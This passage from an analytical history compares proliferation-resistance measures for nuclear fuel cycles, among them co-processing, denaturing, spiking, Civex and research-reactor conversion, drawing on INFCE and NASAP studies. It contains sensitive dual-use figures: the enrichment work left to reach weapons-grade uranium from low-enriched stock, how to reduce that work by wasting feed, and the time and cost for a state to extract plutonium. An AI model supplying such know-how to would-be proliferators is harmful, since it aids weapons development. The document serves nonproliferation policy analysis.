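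The two studies came closest to contradicting each other over breeders. INFCE's breeder group estimated that the long-term diversion risks of a breeder cycle would present no greater difficulties than those of light-water reactors, even on the once-through cycle. This estimate ranks the cycles as equal rather than declining to rank them. The American complaint that INFCE came close to calling all fuel cycles equal is therefore fair as a description of this estimate, though not of the study's general conclusion.

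The breeder group had a case for forecasting equal risk. A world that relied on once-through reactors for decades would need more enrichment and would accumulate spent fuel in many countries, and the radiation that protects the plutonium in that fuel would gradually fade. The Department of Energy acknowledged that more centrifuge plants under national control might bring countries close to a weapons capability without an open decision to acquire one. It also thought the gap between the cycles might narrow. In 1979 it had called recycle and breeder systems "much less proliferation-resistant" than once-through systems, and its final report was more guarded. But the department insisted that the differences would remain until countries had made the necessary improvements in old plants as well as new ones. The breeder group's forecast depended on improvements that nobody had yet shown to work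 on a large scale.

NASAP's preference also had a weakness. Critics of reprocessing had favoured light-water reactors without reprocessing partly because they believed that enrichment and reprocessing plants would be hard to hide. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004), an American research group, published a study by nuclear specialists that it said significantly qualified this view. If a country can build a small reprocessing plant in secret, its spent fuel is less of a safeguard than the 1980 comparison implied. The once-through cycle would still have an advantage, though a smaller one, because a country that already has separated plutonium does not need a secret plant.

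## Mixing and diluting weapons-usable material

The once-through cycle did well in NASAP's comparison because its plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with nearly a hundred times as much uranium. Engineers hoped to protect other fuel cycles similarly, by keeping weapons-usable material diluted. Hanrahan lists ten measures that INFCE considered for reducing misuse, four of which rely on dilution: co-processing, co-conversion, denaturing, and lower-enriched fuel for research reactors. Most of the others add radiation or physical barriers.

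Two mixed elements are much easier to separate than two mixed isotopes of the same element. A chemical plant can separate uranium from plutonium because they are different elements. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them takes an enrichment plant.

### Co-processing and co-conversion

In co-processing, a reprocessing plant runs the extraction so that some of the uranium stays with the plutonium throughout. The product is a mixture containing at most 20 to 25 per cent plutonium by weight. In co-conversion, the plant separates the two elements as usual, then blends the solutions before turning them into oxide powder. A co-conversion plant therefore has pure plutonium inside it, but the plutonium is mixed with uranium before it leaves.

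If plutonium is diluted, a thief has to take much more material to get the same amount of it. One significant quantity, 8 kg, would require 80 kg of a 10 per cent mixture, or 800 kg of a 1 per cent mixture, which is about as dilute as spent fuel. The thief would then have to separate the plutonium chemically. The U.S. Department of Energy thought co-processing would be a substantial barrier to thieves at every stage of the fuel cycle, because the mixed fuel for ordinary reactors is not directly usable in a weapon.

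This protection is weaker for breeder fuel, which contains 15 to 25 per cent plutonium. At 25 per cent, only 32 kg of fuel contains a significant quantity. The department considered fuel in this range weapons-usable in theory, even without chemical separation. A rich mixture made for breeders would therefore be much less protected than fuel made for light-water reactors, although both processes could be called co-processing.

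For a state with a chemical plant, the extra weight hardly matters. The Tokai plant was designed to process 200 tonnes a year, or about 550 kg a day, so a plant of that size could handle 800 kg in a day and a half. According to the Department of Energy, the owner of a co-processing plant could probably get pure plutonium in the same plant by making simple changes to the process settings or by running the normal product through again. Working there would also teach the staff much of what they needed to know to build a separate plant for weapons.

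Co-processing makes little difference for a state that has reactors but no reprocessing plant. The plutonium fuel it imports is mixed oxide whichever process the supplier uses, so it would need its own plant to separate the plutonium. The department estimated that a state starting from pure plutonium oxide could prepare the facilities for tens of weapons a year within a few months, for a few million dollars. Starting from mixed oxide might take up to twice as long. Once the facilities were ready, producing a significant amount of weapons-usable material would take about a week.

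Against a state, co-processing may be more useful for detecting a violation than for preventing one. If countries agreed that no plant should produce pure plutonium, an inspector who found some would have clear evidence of a violation. In an ordinary reprocessing plant, pure plutonium is the normal product, so finding it is not evidence of wrongdoing. This advantage depends on both the agreement and the inspectors, and it would help little if a government openly took over its plant.

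Co-processing was also cheap. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that it would add less than 0.15 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour to the cost of nuclear electricity, which averaged about 15 mills. This comes to at most about $900,000 a year for a large reactor. The department found co-processing the least costly and least intrusive of the measures it assessed, and recommended developing and demonstrating it.

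### Why denaturing works for uranium but not plutonium

Denaturing means mixing a weapons-usable isotope with enough of another isotope of the same element that the mixture will not work in a bomb. Low-enriched uranium fuel already has this protection. Its uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and enough of it prevents an explosive one in the uranium-235. *Interim Assessment of the Denatured 233U Fuel Cycle* (Abbott 1979), a summary of work by several American laboratories and companies, explains that uranium metal with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is unsuitable for weapons. This is why the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is usually drawn at 20 per cent.

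Plutonium has no isotope that can dilute it enough to prevent its use in weapons, as uranium-238 can for uranium. Plutonium-240 makes a weapon harder to design, but it can take part in a fast chain reaction. Some engineers proposed adding plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat. The U.S. Department of Energy replied that a weapon-maker could easily overcome the heating problem, and that raising plutonium's rate of neutron emission would not prevent its use in weapons either. The department did not publish the supporting details because they would have revealed too much about weapon design. Outsiders therefore could not check all of the argument, but the department's position agrees with what American weapon designers had said about reactor-grade plutonium.

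Adding uranium-238 to plutonium dilutes it, but the two can be separated chemically, and a state with a reprocessing plant already has the equipment to do so. Reversing the dilution of uranium-235 requires an enrichment plant, which fewer countries had in 1980.

### How much enrichment work is left

Low-enriched uranium is closer to weapons material than its percentage suggests. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). They first give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

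V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

An enrichment plant splits its feed (F kilograms) into an enriched product (P) and depleted leftovers called tails (T). The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in:

SWU = P·V(x of product) + T·V(x of tails) − F·V(x of feed)

A plant enriches natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, to 90 per cent and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. Because no uranium-235 is lost, each kilogram of product requires (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218.2 kg, of natural uranium. The other 217.2 kg become tails. The separative work per kilogram of product is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 separative work units.

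If the plant makes 4 per cent uranium instead, each kilogram takes only 5.28 units. But making 1 kg at 90 per cent requires 24.2 kg at 4 per cent, so the plant has already done 128 (24.2 × 5.28) of the 193 units. The same calculation for 20 per cent uranium gives 174 units.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | None | 193 SWU |
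| Uranium at 4% | 24 kg | 128 SWU (66%) | 65 SWU |
| Uranium at 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU (90%) | 18 SWU |

Most of the work comes early because that is when the plant removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. By the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent, the plant has reduced 218 kg of material to 24 kg. The later steps raise the percentage much further but handle far less uranium.

An owner with plenty of low-enriched fuel could reduce the remaining enrichment work further by wasting some of the fuel. Starting with 44 kg of 4 per cent uranium instead of 24 kg, and discarding tails at 2 per cent, would cut the work from 65 units to about 34. A government in a hurry might accept this waste, though a commercial operator never would.

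The enrichment work needed is small compared with what a power programme uses. A significant quantity of uranium at 90 per cent weighs about 28 kg, and making it takes about 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium, 1,800 from 4 per cent uranium or 510 from 20 per cent uranium. A plant just large enough to supply a big reactor with 25 tonnes of 4 per cent fuel a year does about 132,000 units in that time. It would do the work for one significant quantity in about 15 days from natural uranium, 5 days from 4 per cent uranium or a day and a half from 20 per cent uranium. These times exclude any changes to the plant, which would be much easier in some types than in others.

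Isotopic dilution is therefore only as effective as the limits on enrichment plants. Diluted uranium would be useless for weapons to a thief without an enrichment plant, or to a government that has none and cannot build one. But a government with its own plant could enrich the uranium again, and much of the enrichment needed for a weapon would already have been done.

### Denatured thorium fuel

The most ambitious denaturing plan relied on uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium and which works in weapons about as well as plutonium. In 1976, Harold Feiveson and Theodore Taylor of Princeton University proposed running reactors on uranium-233 mixed with uranium-238. They hoped to breed new fuel without shipping fresh plutonium fuel to reactors around the world.

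The American laboratories took 12 per cent as the highest safe share of uranium-233 in the uranium. This was stricter than the 20 per cent limit for uranium-235 because uranium-233 sustains a chain reaction more readily. As Abbott describes it, the fresh fuel would contain 2.6 per cent uranium-233, 19.4 per cent uranium-238 and 78 per cent thorium. Removing the thorium chemically would leave uranium containing about 12 per cent uranium-233, which would need further enrichment. The fuel would also be radioactive because reactors make a little uranium-232 along with the uranium-233.

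The plan could not avoid producing plutonium, because some of the uranium-238 used to denature the fuel would turn into plutonium in the reactor. The spent fuel would contain less plutonium than ordinary spent fuel, since thorium would replace most of the uranium-238. Southern Science Applications' *Issues and potential program on denatured fuel utilization* estimated that denatured fuel could reduce plutonium production in existing light-water reactors by a factor of four or more. Reducing it further would require removing more uranium-238, which would leave the remaining uranium too highly enriched.

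A thief who stole fresh denatured fuel could not use it in a weapon without an enrichment plant. A thief who wanted the plutonium in spent denatured fuel would have to handle intensely radioactive material and, for a pressurised water reactor, steal about three times as many assemblies as with ordinary fuel. Abbott reasonably thought that anyone who wanted plutonium would look for it elsewhere.

A state with centrifuges would have an easier task. Enriching a kilogram from 12 to 90 per cent takes about 29 units of separative work, less than half the work needed from 4 per cent. Uranium-233 is also easier to separate from uranium-238 than uranium-235 is, because the difference in mass is larger, and a weapon needs less of it. Abbott estimated that a state willing to handle the radioactive uranium-232 would need only 3 to 20 per cent of the centrifuge capacity required to enrich ordinary low-enriched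 fuel to weapons grade. Removing the uranium-232 would take considerably more capacity. Abbott called the isotopic barrier formidable but not absolute, and expected it to weaken as enrichment technology spread. A country able to overcome it could probably also enrich natural uranium or ordinary fuel, so it might not need denatured fuel at all.

Uranium-233 does not occur in nature, so it would also have to be made. The laboratories concluded that in the long term, reactors running on plutonium would have to produce it. The plan put these reactors and the reprocessing plants in secure international centres and sent only denatured or low-enriched fuel to reactors elsewhere. This had the advantage of using up plutonium, but the centres would have to separate and handle it. The U.S. Department of Energy expected that building up enough uranium-233 to supply many reactors would take several decades.

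### How NASAP rated the measures

The U.S. Department of Energy found that co-processing and co-conversion would increase resistance to theft and have little or no effect on the IAEA's ability to apply safeguards. It gave these ratings in words rather than numbers, consistent with its refusal to construct an index.

The ratings for states were less clear-cut. The department gave co-processing an "increased" rating whether or not the plants and material were under safeguards, but added that the rating depended on how easily the owner could modify the plant to produce pure plutonium. It thought this would probably be easy, which weakens the rating. It expected "little or no change" from co-conversion when a state used plants or material outside safeguards. A co-conversion plant separates the plutonium before blending it, so the owner would only have to skip the blending.

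The department assessed denaturing separately, by comparing it with other fuel cycles. In countries that had only reactors, it thought denatured uranium-233 fuel would resist proliferation better than plutonium fuel but somewhat less well than ordinary low-enriched fuel on the once-through cycle. A country that already used low-enriched fuel and did not reprocess therefore had little reason to change. Where a country had its own reprocessing plant, the department saw no advantage in denaturing, because the government could still seize a lot of plutonium. It concluded that the value of denatured systems would depend far more on international controls over the sensitive plants than on the fuel itself.

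The Department of Energy concluded that none of the technical measures for plutonium removed the danger that a government might take over its own plant and have weapons-usable material within a very short time. But it still thought the cheaper ones, such as co-processing, would have some benefit against states. This seems fair, since co-processing would make theft harder and could make cheating easier to recognise. At about 1 per cent of the cost of electricity, it was worth doing even if it could not stop a determined government.

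### Converting research reactors

Dilution was most successful in research reactors. Many ran on uranium enriched to about 90 per cent because it fits many fissile atoms into a small core, which gives researchers an intense supply of neutrons. Converting a reactor means replacing this fuel with uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. To keep enough uranium-235 in the core, engineers have to pack more uranium into each fuel element, and some reactors need a new type of fuel to do this.

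A thief or a government might find enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in the fuel store of a single research reactor. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a typical 20-megawatt research reactor used about 60 fuel elements a year, each containing about 200 grams of highly enriched uranium. At that rate, 12 kg a year, a significant quantity of about 28 kg was a little over two years' supply. Manufacturers made the fuel to special order, and operators typically kept several years' worth on site unless someone took steps to limit stocks. The stores were often at universities or laboratories where researchers wanted to come and go freely.

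After conversion, a thief would find only uranium that needs further enrichment. So would a government without an enrichment plant, but a government with one would have nine tenths of the work already done if the fuel was close to 20 per cent. Natural uranium would avoid this head start, but a 20-megawatt reactor running on it makes about 5 kg of plutonium a year, compared with about 0.5 kg when running on uranium at 10 to 20 per cent. The department therefore favoured an average enrichment of between 3 and 20 per cent as the best compromise between the two dangers.

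The research reactors the department counted in 1980 together needed about 1,200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. The department thought about 90 of the 150 or so reactors could already switch to fuel enriched to 20 per cent without losing much performance, and that another 35 could switch to fuel enriched to 45 per cent. It expected better fuels to let all but five use 20 per cent enrichment.

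Progress since then has been slow but substantial. The U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American conversion programme, had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 104 research reactors and five medical isotope facilities when it published *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA and Japan converted 110th research reactor and facility together* (2024) reported the next conversion, at Kyoto University. After two reactor cores there were converted, NNSA put the worldwide total at 111.

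This total includes reactors that closed as well as those that changed their fuel. Dividing it by the 150 reactors of 1980 would not give a success rate, because the two counts cover different facilities. But a closed reactor no longer needs highly enriched fuel, and the programme also removes material left at closed reactors. In 2026 American, Venezuelan and IAEA staff removed the last highly enriched uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 reactor, which had been shut since the early 1990s. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) put the amount at about 13.5 kg of uranium. This is less than a significant quantity, but it had stayed at the site for more than three decades after the reactor shut.

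Converting reactors to low-enriched fuel worked better than the measures for plutonium, mainly because it took the weapons-usable material out of use. Once a reactor has been converted and its old fuel removed, its owner has no highly enriched uranium to seize and no equipment on site for making more. The owner of a co-processing plant still has both the plutonium and the machinery to purify it.

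Conversion, unlike reprocessing, also had sustained international agreement. France, West Germany, the United States and the IAEA were already studying lower-enriched fuels in 1980, and lowering enrichment was one of the few subjects on which American officials thought INFCE had supported their position. Agreement was relatively easy because no country's electricity supply depended on highly enriched research fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy also thought operators should welcome conversion, since less dangerous fuel would allow them to relax security and admit researchers more easily. Few plants made the fuel, which must have made the change easier to coordinate.

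Despite the agreement, Germany's FRM II reactor near Munich started up on highly enriched uranium in 2004, more than two decades after INFCE. According to NNSA, many of the reactors still using this fuel have unusual designs and demanding performance requirements that no approved low-enriched fuel can meet. GAO lists highly enriched uranium for research reactors and medical isotope production among the materials that NNSA still supplies. In its budget request for 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) still asked for money to convert or shut down such facilities.

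Two of the hardest cases moved forward in late 2026. Belgium's nuclear research centre asked regulators to let it run the BR2 reactor on lower-enriched fuel and submitted a safety assessment (gHale, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*, 2026). For FRM II, the French company Framatome made the first fuel plates from depleted uranium, a step towards producing the low-enriched fuel itself (World Nuclear News, *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion*, 2026).

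## Making material radioactive or hard to reach

Spent fuel is hard to steal because it is intensely radioactive, and reprocessing removes that protection. Spiking, pre-irradiation and partial processing, three of the measures on Hanrahan's list, would restore some of it. Co-location and physical barriers change the plant, not the material.

### Putting radiation back

Spiking means adding a strongly radioactive substance, such as cobalt-60, to purified plutonium. Operators can add the substance as a solution or, after the plutonium is converted to oxide, as a powder.

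In partial processing, the plant leaves some fission products in the plutonium. Sorenson, Roberts and colleagues (1979), in *Proliferation Resistance Design of a Plutonium Cycle*, put the share left in at 2 to 5 per cent. They were working on the Department of Energy's Proliferation Resistance Engineering Program, part of NASAP. An ordinary plant removes about 99 per cent of the fission products in its first extraction and nearly all the rest in later ones, so its operators would have to run it inefficiently on purpose. The method relies on short-lived fission products, so it works only with fuel that has recently left a reactor.

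Pre-irradiation adds a radiation barrier at the end of the process. The plant makes plutonium fuel free of fission products, then runs the finished fuel in a reactor for a while before shipping it, so that new fission products form inside the sealed rods. Until then, the plutonium has no such barrier.

All these barriers fade with time: cobalt-60, for example, loses half its radioactivity about every five years.

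The U.S. Department of Energy judged that a radiation level of tens to a hundred rem (a unit of radiation dose) an hour, measured a metre away, would force a state that wanted tens of weapons to process the material behind shielding. Spent fuel still gives off about this much radiation 100 to 150 years after leaving the reactor. But this level would not stop a thief at once. Without treatment, a dose of 400 to 500 rem within a few hours kills about half the people who receive it. At 100 rem an hour, someone standing a metre away would take four or five hours to receive that dose, though someone carrying the material would receive it much sooner.

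Sorenson and colleagues thought that deterring diversion would take far more radiation, perhaps thousands of roentgens an hour from each kilogram at a distance of one or two feet. For 8 kg, this means 1,500 rem an hour or more at a metre, at least 15 times the top of the department's range. Part of the gap probably comes from the different aims, since it takes less radiation to make a government build shielding than to keep a reckless thief from picking up the material.

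### What a thief or a state would need

A thief would need a heavy shielded container to move the material and a shielded workshop with remote tools to purify it. According to Sorenson and colleagues, separating plutonium from cobalt or from leftover fission products takes no longer than separating it from uranium. But the work is more complicated behind shielding, and more likely to fail. The Department of Energy expected all three measures to add protection against the less sophisticated groups.

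A state that has reactors but no reprocessing plant would face a similar problem but would have more money and time. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated what such a state would need to produce material for tens of weapons a year.

| Starting material | Time to prepare a plant | Cost | Time from taking the material to having it in weapons-usable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure plutonium oxide | A few months | A few million dollars | Days or weeks |
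| Clean mixed oxide fuel | Up to twice as long | A few million dollars | About a week |
| Mixed oxide fuel with a radiation barrier | Perhaps 3–5 months more than for clean material | Not stated | Slightly longer than for clean fuel |
| Spent fuel | One to two years | A few tens of millions of dollars | A few weeks |

Almost all the extra time is spent building the plant, before the state takes any fuel. The department saw this as an advantage because other countries would have longer to notice the work. If they did not notice, the state could finish the plant, then seize the fuel and have weapons-usable material within weeks, nearly as fast as without the barrier.

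A state with its own reprocessing plant already has shielded cells and remote tools. To undo spiking, it only has to stop adding cobalt. Partial processing is a little harder to undo, because the operators have to adjust the process, as they would with co-processing. Pre-irradiation does not need to be undone, because the plutonium inside the plant is clean anyway. The department concluded that none of the three would have much effect against a sudden diversion in such a country.

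### The cost to honest operators and inspectors

Making fuel radioactive also makes it harder for everyone who handles it legitimately. Workers can make ordinary mixed oxide fuel with fairly light protection, but if the powder were spiked with radioactive material, the plant would have to press and grind the pellets, load the rods and weld them shut by remote control behind heavy shielding. In the breeder reactor that Sorenson and colleagues used as their model, fresh fuel arrived by truck in lightly shielded containers, one assembly in each, and staff checked it for damage before storing it. Spiked fuel would need shielded casks and remote handling at the reactor too. Pre-irradiation would avoid the need for remote fabrication, but the operator would need access to a reactor before shipping the fuel, and the fuel would still have to travel in shielded casks.

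Co-processing was cheap, but the U.S. Department of Energy expected radiation barriers to have significant economic costs and to pose "large but uncertain risks to the public and operating staff". The department did not estimate the dose to workers in its assessment of these measures.

Inspectors would also have a harder job. They measure much of the plutonium in a plant from outside its container, using the radiation it gives off, and a strong source of gamma rays mixed into the material would mask that radiation. The department thought a radiation barrier would make most of these methods ineffective, including many that American laboratories had spent years developing. But the added gamma rays would also make it easier for a detector at a door to pick up material on its way out.

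Whether radiation helps or hinders inspectors depends on how a state cheats. Radiation makes it harder to carry plutonium out of the building unnoticed, but also makes it harder to tell from the accounts that some is missing. A government that removed small amounts over several years through a route the detectors did not cover might be less likely to be caught if the plutonium were spiked. The department still thought spiking and partial processing might have some advantages against secret diversion. This may be right, but making the accounts less reliable is not worthwhile unless the detectors at the exits are very good.

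### Fewer journeys and fewer openings

Co-location means putting the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant on the same site. Conventionally, the plants are on separate sites and separated plutonium travels between them by road or rail, which is the part of the cycle most exposed to theft. On a shared site, the plutonium might travel only a few feet, and a thief would have to break into a guarded complex rather than ambush a truck.

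Engineers were already moving in this direction. According to Sorenson and colleagues, existing plants had been designed to send plutonium to fuel fabricators as a nitrate solution. In the plants then being designed, the reprocessor would first convert it into solid oxide. Later plants might take in spent fuel and produce fresh fuel within a single building.

Joining the plants could also reduce the amount of plutonium waiting between them. Barnwell, a commercial reprocessing plant in South Carolina, had storage for 8,000 kg of plutonium in solution, or a thousand significant quantities. Sorenson and colleagues expected plant managers to resist smaller stores, because large reserves let a plant keep running when supplies stop.

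Co-location by itself does very little to stop a state from proliferating. The U.S. Department of Energy expected it to have little or no effect on national proliferation, except that inspectors might work more effectively at a combined site and countries might come to rely on fewer, larger plants. A combined site may even help a government that wants to seize plutonium, since everything it needs is in one place.

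Physical barriers make it harder to reach the plutonium in a plant or to change what the plant does. The last purification stages of a conventional reprocessing plant have relatively little penetrating radiation, so someone with access could draw off kilograms of plutonium solution through sampling lines or pump galleries into containers with little or no shielding. Sorenson and colleagues suggested fewer access points and sampling lines that let through only a little liquid at a time. They also suggested placing highly radioactive vessels among the cleaner ones, so that no part of the process was safe to enter.

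Proposals to slow a government that wanted to rebuild the plant included cramped cells with small hatches, no spare space and few spare pipes. Another option was to leave out the spray nozzles that wash radioactive material off the equipment, because a crew cannot safely enter a cell until it has been cleaned.

These features would also slow legitimate repairs. Operators want spare pipes, storage between stages and room to work because plants break down and processes change. A crew without spray nozzles has to wait longer or accept a higher radiation dose. There was some evidence that a reprocessing plant could manage with little access. British engineers at Windscale had designed one on the principle that nobody would ever repair or alter the equipment in its radioactive cells, and Sorenson and colleagues judged the approach successful. But that plant did not have to withstand a government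 trying to convert it. The Department of Energy added that such features would be hard to fit to existing plants.

### Civex

In 1978 Walter Marshall of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, proposed Civex, a reprocessing plant that combined several of these ideas. It was meant for breeder reactors, which tolerate fission products in their fuel better than ordinary reactors do. The plant would not produce pure plutonium at any stage. It would leave uranium and some fission products with the plutonium and turn this radioactive mixture into new fuel.

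The fission products mattered because dilution alone gives breeder fuel only limited protection. Sorenson and colleagues describe further features meant to keep the operator from modifying the plant to purify the plutonium. The layout would prevent anyone from sending the product back through the process. The plant would also purify its uranium by turning it into a gas instead of by solvent extraction, presumably so that the operator would have no spare extraction equipment to use on plutonium.

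Civex was a more serious attempt than spiking to prevent proliferation by a state. The owner of a spiking plant can remove the barrier by leaving out the radioactive additive, while the owner of a Civex plant would have to rebuild part of a highly radioactive building. If the rebuilding took many months and inspectors were present, other countries would have real warning.

The U.S. Department of Energy found that nobody had settled whether a plant of this type, with radioactive material throughout, was practical or could prevent abuse by its own operators. The answer would depend on design details that did not yet exist. The drawbacks were clearer. The radiation would interfere with inspectors' measurements throughout the plant, normal operation would cost more, and the staff would learn skills useful for a weapons programme, as they would at a co-processing plant.

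The department also wrote that nobody had demonstrated a reprocessing method that an operator could not use, or readily modify, to separate plutonium. Starr had a chance to dispute this, since he sat on NASAP's outside review panel and sent the department written comments on the draft. The department's objection seems fair for a proposal at that stage, though it does not show that a well-designed Civex plant would fail. The department thought pyrometallurgy, another process for breeder fuel, might resist diversion better, but it had done only preliminary analysis.

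### Plants that resist their own host

The Proliferation Resistance Engineering Program started from the case that the other measures handled worst, in which a host government seized a large international centre. The hypothetical centre had a reprocessing plant, a fuel plant and eight breeder reactors. The program's engineers aimed to keep the government from getting weapons-usable plutonium for four to six weeks.

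Sorenson and colleagues chose this target because a delay of days would be too short and a delay of months seemed impossible to achieve across the whole site. (Elsewhere in the study they give eight weeks.) Some parts of the site could be made to delay a government for months, but this would not help if it could take plutonium from a nearby storeroom. Every route therefore had to take about as long as the others, and at least as long as extracting plutonium from spent fuel in a secret plant. The engineers concluded that spiking and co-processing were not enough to meet this standard.

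They added two kinds of "use-denial". Passive features, such as the small hatches and crowded cells, work without anyone doing anything. Active ones need a command from a control centre, which would respond in steps as a takeover became more certain:

- At first it could shut the plant down or cancel the codes that operate its valves, which staff could quickly reverse.
- It could then destroy instrument wiring and computer codes, which someone would have to repair.
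- As a last resort it could dump plutonium into radioactive waste, fill a vault with foam, or set off thermite in the storage cans. Thermite burns at a very high temperature and would turn the plutonium into a slag that is difficult to convert back.

The controllers might have to decide before they knew what was happening. The engineers wrote that a demonstration by several thousand students outside the gates could be genuine or could be cover for a takeover. The host would also have plenty of time to prepare. The engineers assumed it would know everything about the design except the changeable codes, and would employ experts who could plan ways around the system from the start.

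The engineers estimated that extra design work and equipment would each add less than 2 per cent to the centre's total cost, and that staff costs would rise by less than 10 per cent. These were early estimates for a concept they called plausible but not yet ready for even a conceptual definition. The thermite method still needed development for larger items such as fuel assemblies.

Their main conclusion was that use-denial could allow time for an international response if a host government took over the centre. They expected governments to accept passive features more readily than active ones, which is plausible, since few governments would want foreigners to be able to wreck a plant on their soil.

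The U.S. Department of Energy was more doubtful in its final assessment. It thought active measures would clearly help against a raid by an outside group but would offer little protection if the operators themselves took over. Much of this disagreement depends on who holds the codes. Code holders at a centre with an international staff might use them against the host, whereas those at an ordinary national plant would be working for the government that wanted the plutonium.

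### What a delay is worth

The Department of Energy rated all these measures as increasing resistance to theft. For states, it gave separate ratings for plants and material with and without international safeguards.

| Measure | Resistance to a state without safeguards | Resistance to a state under safeguards | Effect on IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-irradiation | Increased, with doubts | Increased, with doubts | Little or none |
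| Spiking | Increased, with doubts | Increased, with doubts | Degraded |
| Partial processing | Increased, with doubts | Increased, with doubts | Degraded |
| Physical barriers | Little or no change | Increased | Enhanced |
| Active use-denial | Not applicable | Increased | Little or none |
| International fuel centres, including co-location | Little or no change | Increased | Enhanced |

The U.S. Department of Energy's doubts concern countries with their own reprocessing plants, whose owners could leave out the radiation barrier or undo it.

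Physical barriers such as walls and hatches are rated as almost useless without safeguards but somewhat useful with them. This makes sense because such barriers only delay a government. The extra weeks give others more time to notice the work, but they matter little if nobody is looking.

A delay therefore helps only if it is longer than the time other countries need to notice the breach, agree on what it means and respond. An open takeover of an international centre is obvious on the first day, so nearly all of the four to six weeks would be available for a response. A secret plant for purifying imported fuel is much harder to detect. Three to five extra months of building could help a great deal if an intelligence agency found the site early, but would not help if the first sign was the missing fuel.

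Detection also has to lead to a timely response. The U.S. Department of Energy pointed out that the risk of exposure can deter a government only if it expects to be caught and to face a response. Sorenson and colleagues simply assumed that four to six weeks would be adequate for diplomacy. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 was plain to see, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within four days, but the military campaign to reverse the invasion began only after five and a half months. A six-week delay at a plant would have left enough time for the sanctions but not for the campaign.

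## The finding on thieves and states, and how governments read it

According to Hanrahan's summary, INFCE's participants concluded that technical measures as a group had "a powerful influence" on the danger of theft but "only a limited influence" on the danger of proliferation. They judged safeguards more important than technical measures, and institutional measures "potentially more important" than technical ones.

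Hanrahan's summary does not say whether safeguards or institutions ranked first. The Commission of the European Communities gave a complete order of "importance and effectiveness": institutional measures, then improved safeguards, then technical measures. It reported that INFCE put institutional measures first partly because they could also make fuel supplies more secure and improve the use of resources. The participants' joint communiqué, which Skjoldebrand reprinted, lists technical, legal and institutional measures and possible developments in safeguards without ranking them. Hanrahan and the Commission both report the contrast between theft and proliferation, so it is better established as INFCE's view than the full order is.

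The Commission was also more cautious about theft. It wrote that technical measures "can be effective" against terrorists, and that guarding against them was, and should remain, mainly a national responsibility. Technical measures therefore did best on a problem that governments mostly wanted to handle nationally. Governments still reached some international agreement on it, and a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material opened for signature on 3 March 1980, five days after INFCE's final plenary, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Nineteenth Plenary Meeting* (1981).

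Technical measures and safeguards overlapped. Hanrahan's list of ten technical measures includes improved safeguards, although the verdict treats safeguards as a separate and more important group. Inspectors also depend on technology, such as seals and cameras. The verdict is best understood as a judgement on changes to the material, the process or the plant, rather than on all technology used against proliferation.

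INFCE gave no scale for "importance". According to the Commission, the study had found it arbitrary to rank the sensitive points of the fuel cycle by risk, so its ranking of types of measure is a little odd. The ranking has some justification, because the risk of a fuel cycle varies a lot from country to country, but almost everywhere the owner of a plant can change what happens inside it.

### Why a government is harder to stop than a thief

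The case for the verdict depends on five assumptions about governments, and most thieves do not meet them.

| Assumption about a government | Does it also hold for a thief? |
|---|---|
| It controls the plant and lawfully holds the material | No, though an employee may have access |
| It has trained staff, equipment and time | Rarely |
| It can change the process | No |
| It can build a separate route to a bomb | Almost certainly not |
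| It has political reasons to want weapons and will accept high costs | Possibly |

A government can usually take control of the nuclear plants on its territory, even if a private company owns them, and the guards who keep thieves out answer to its laws. It has no such power over a plant abroad, and it has less over a plant at home that several countries own and staff. Multinational ownership directly weakens the government's control, which is the best reason to rank institutional measures above changes to the process. The host country could still seize a multinational plant, but it would be taking other countries' property in front of their staff.

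Countries differ greatly in staff and equipment. Diluted or radioactive fuel could be a serious obstacle for a country with one imported research reactor, but not for one that already reprocesses spent fuel. The National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) lists the proliferator's resources and technical capabilities among the factors that influence risk, alongside the design of the nuclear system. INFCE's "limited influence" is therefore an average over very different cases, and it probably overstates the effect of technical fixes on the most capable countries and understates it for the least capable.

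Governments have more time than thieves mainly before they break the rules. They can prepare for years, whereas a thief has to move and purify the stolen material in hiding while people are already searching for it. Once a government openly seizes material, it has only until other countries respond.

How easily a government can change the process depends on the measure. It can easily stop spiking, but rebuilding a Civex plant is harder. A converted research reactor has no process on site to reverse.

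The possibility of a separate, secret route limits what any measure at civilian plants can achieve. It is not a reason to prefer safeguards to technical measures, because inspectors who visit only declared plants may miss a secret one.

The Commission reported that INFCE had stressed that acquiring nuclear weapons is a political decision, which governments make for reasons of national security. This is hard to dispute, and the National Academies' *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* traces the motivation to a state's "deepest fears and ambitions". But INFCE's remit had excluded motives, so its participants assumed this rather than established it. Even if the decision is political, extra cost and delay may well deter a government that is undecided or wants weapons only mildly. Political motivation also does not distinguish governments from terrorists, who may be just as determined and are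 held back mainly by a lack of means.

A group might also seize plutonium on behalf of a government, as Charles Van Doren of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out. His paper appears in *Reconciling Energy Needs and Non-Proliferation* (1979), a collection from a conference held in Bonn by DGAP, the German foreign-policy institute. The group would still have to cope with the weight and radiation of protected material while stealing it, but a government with a suitable plant could purify it after delivery. Technical measures therefore have a "powerful" influence on theft only if the thief is not supplying such a government.

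### The European readings

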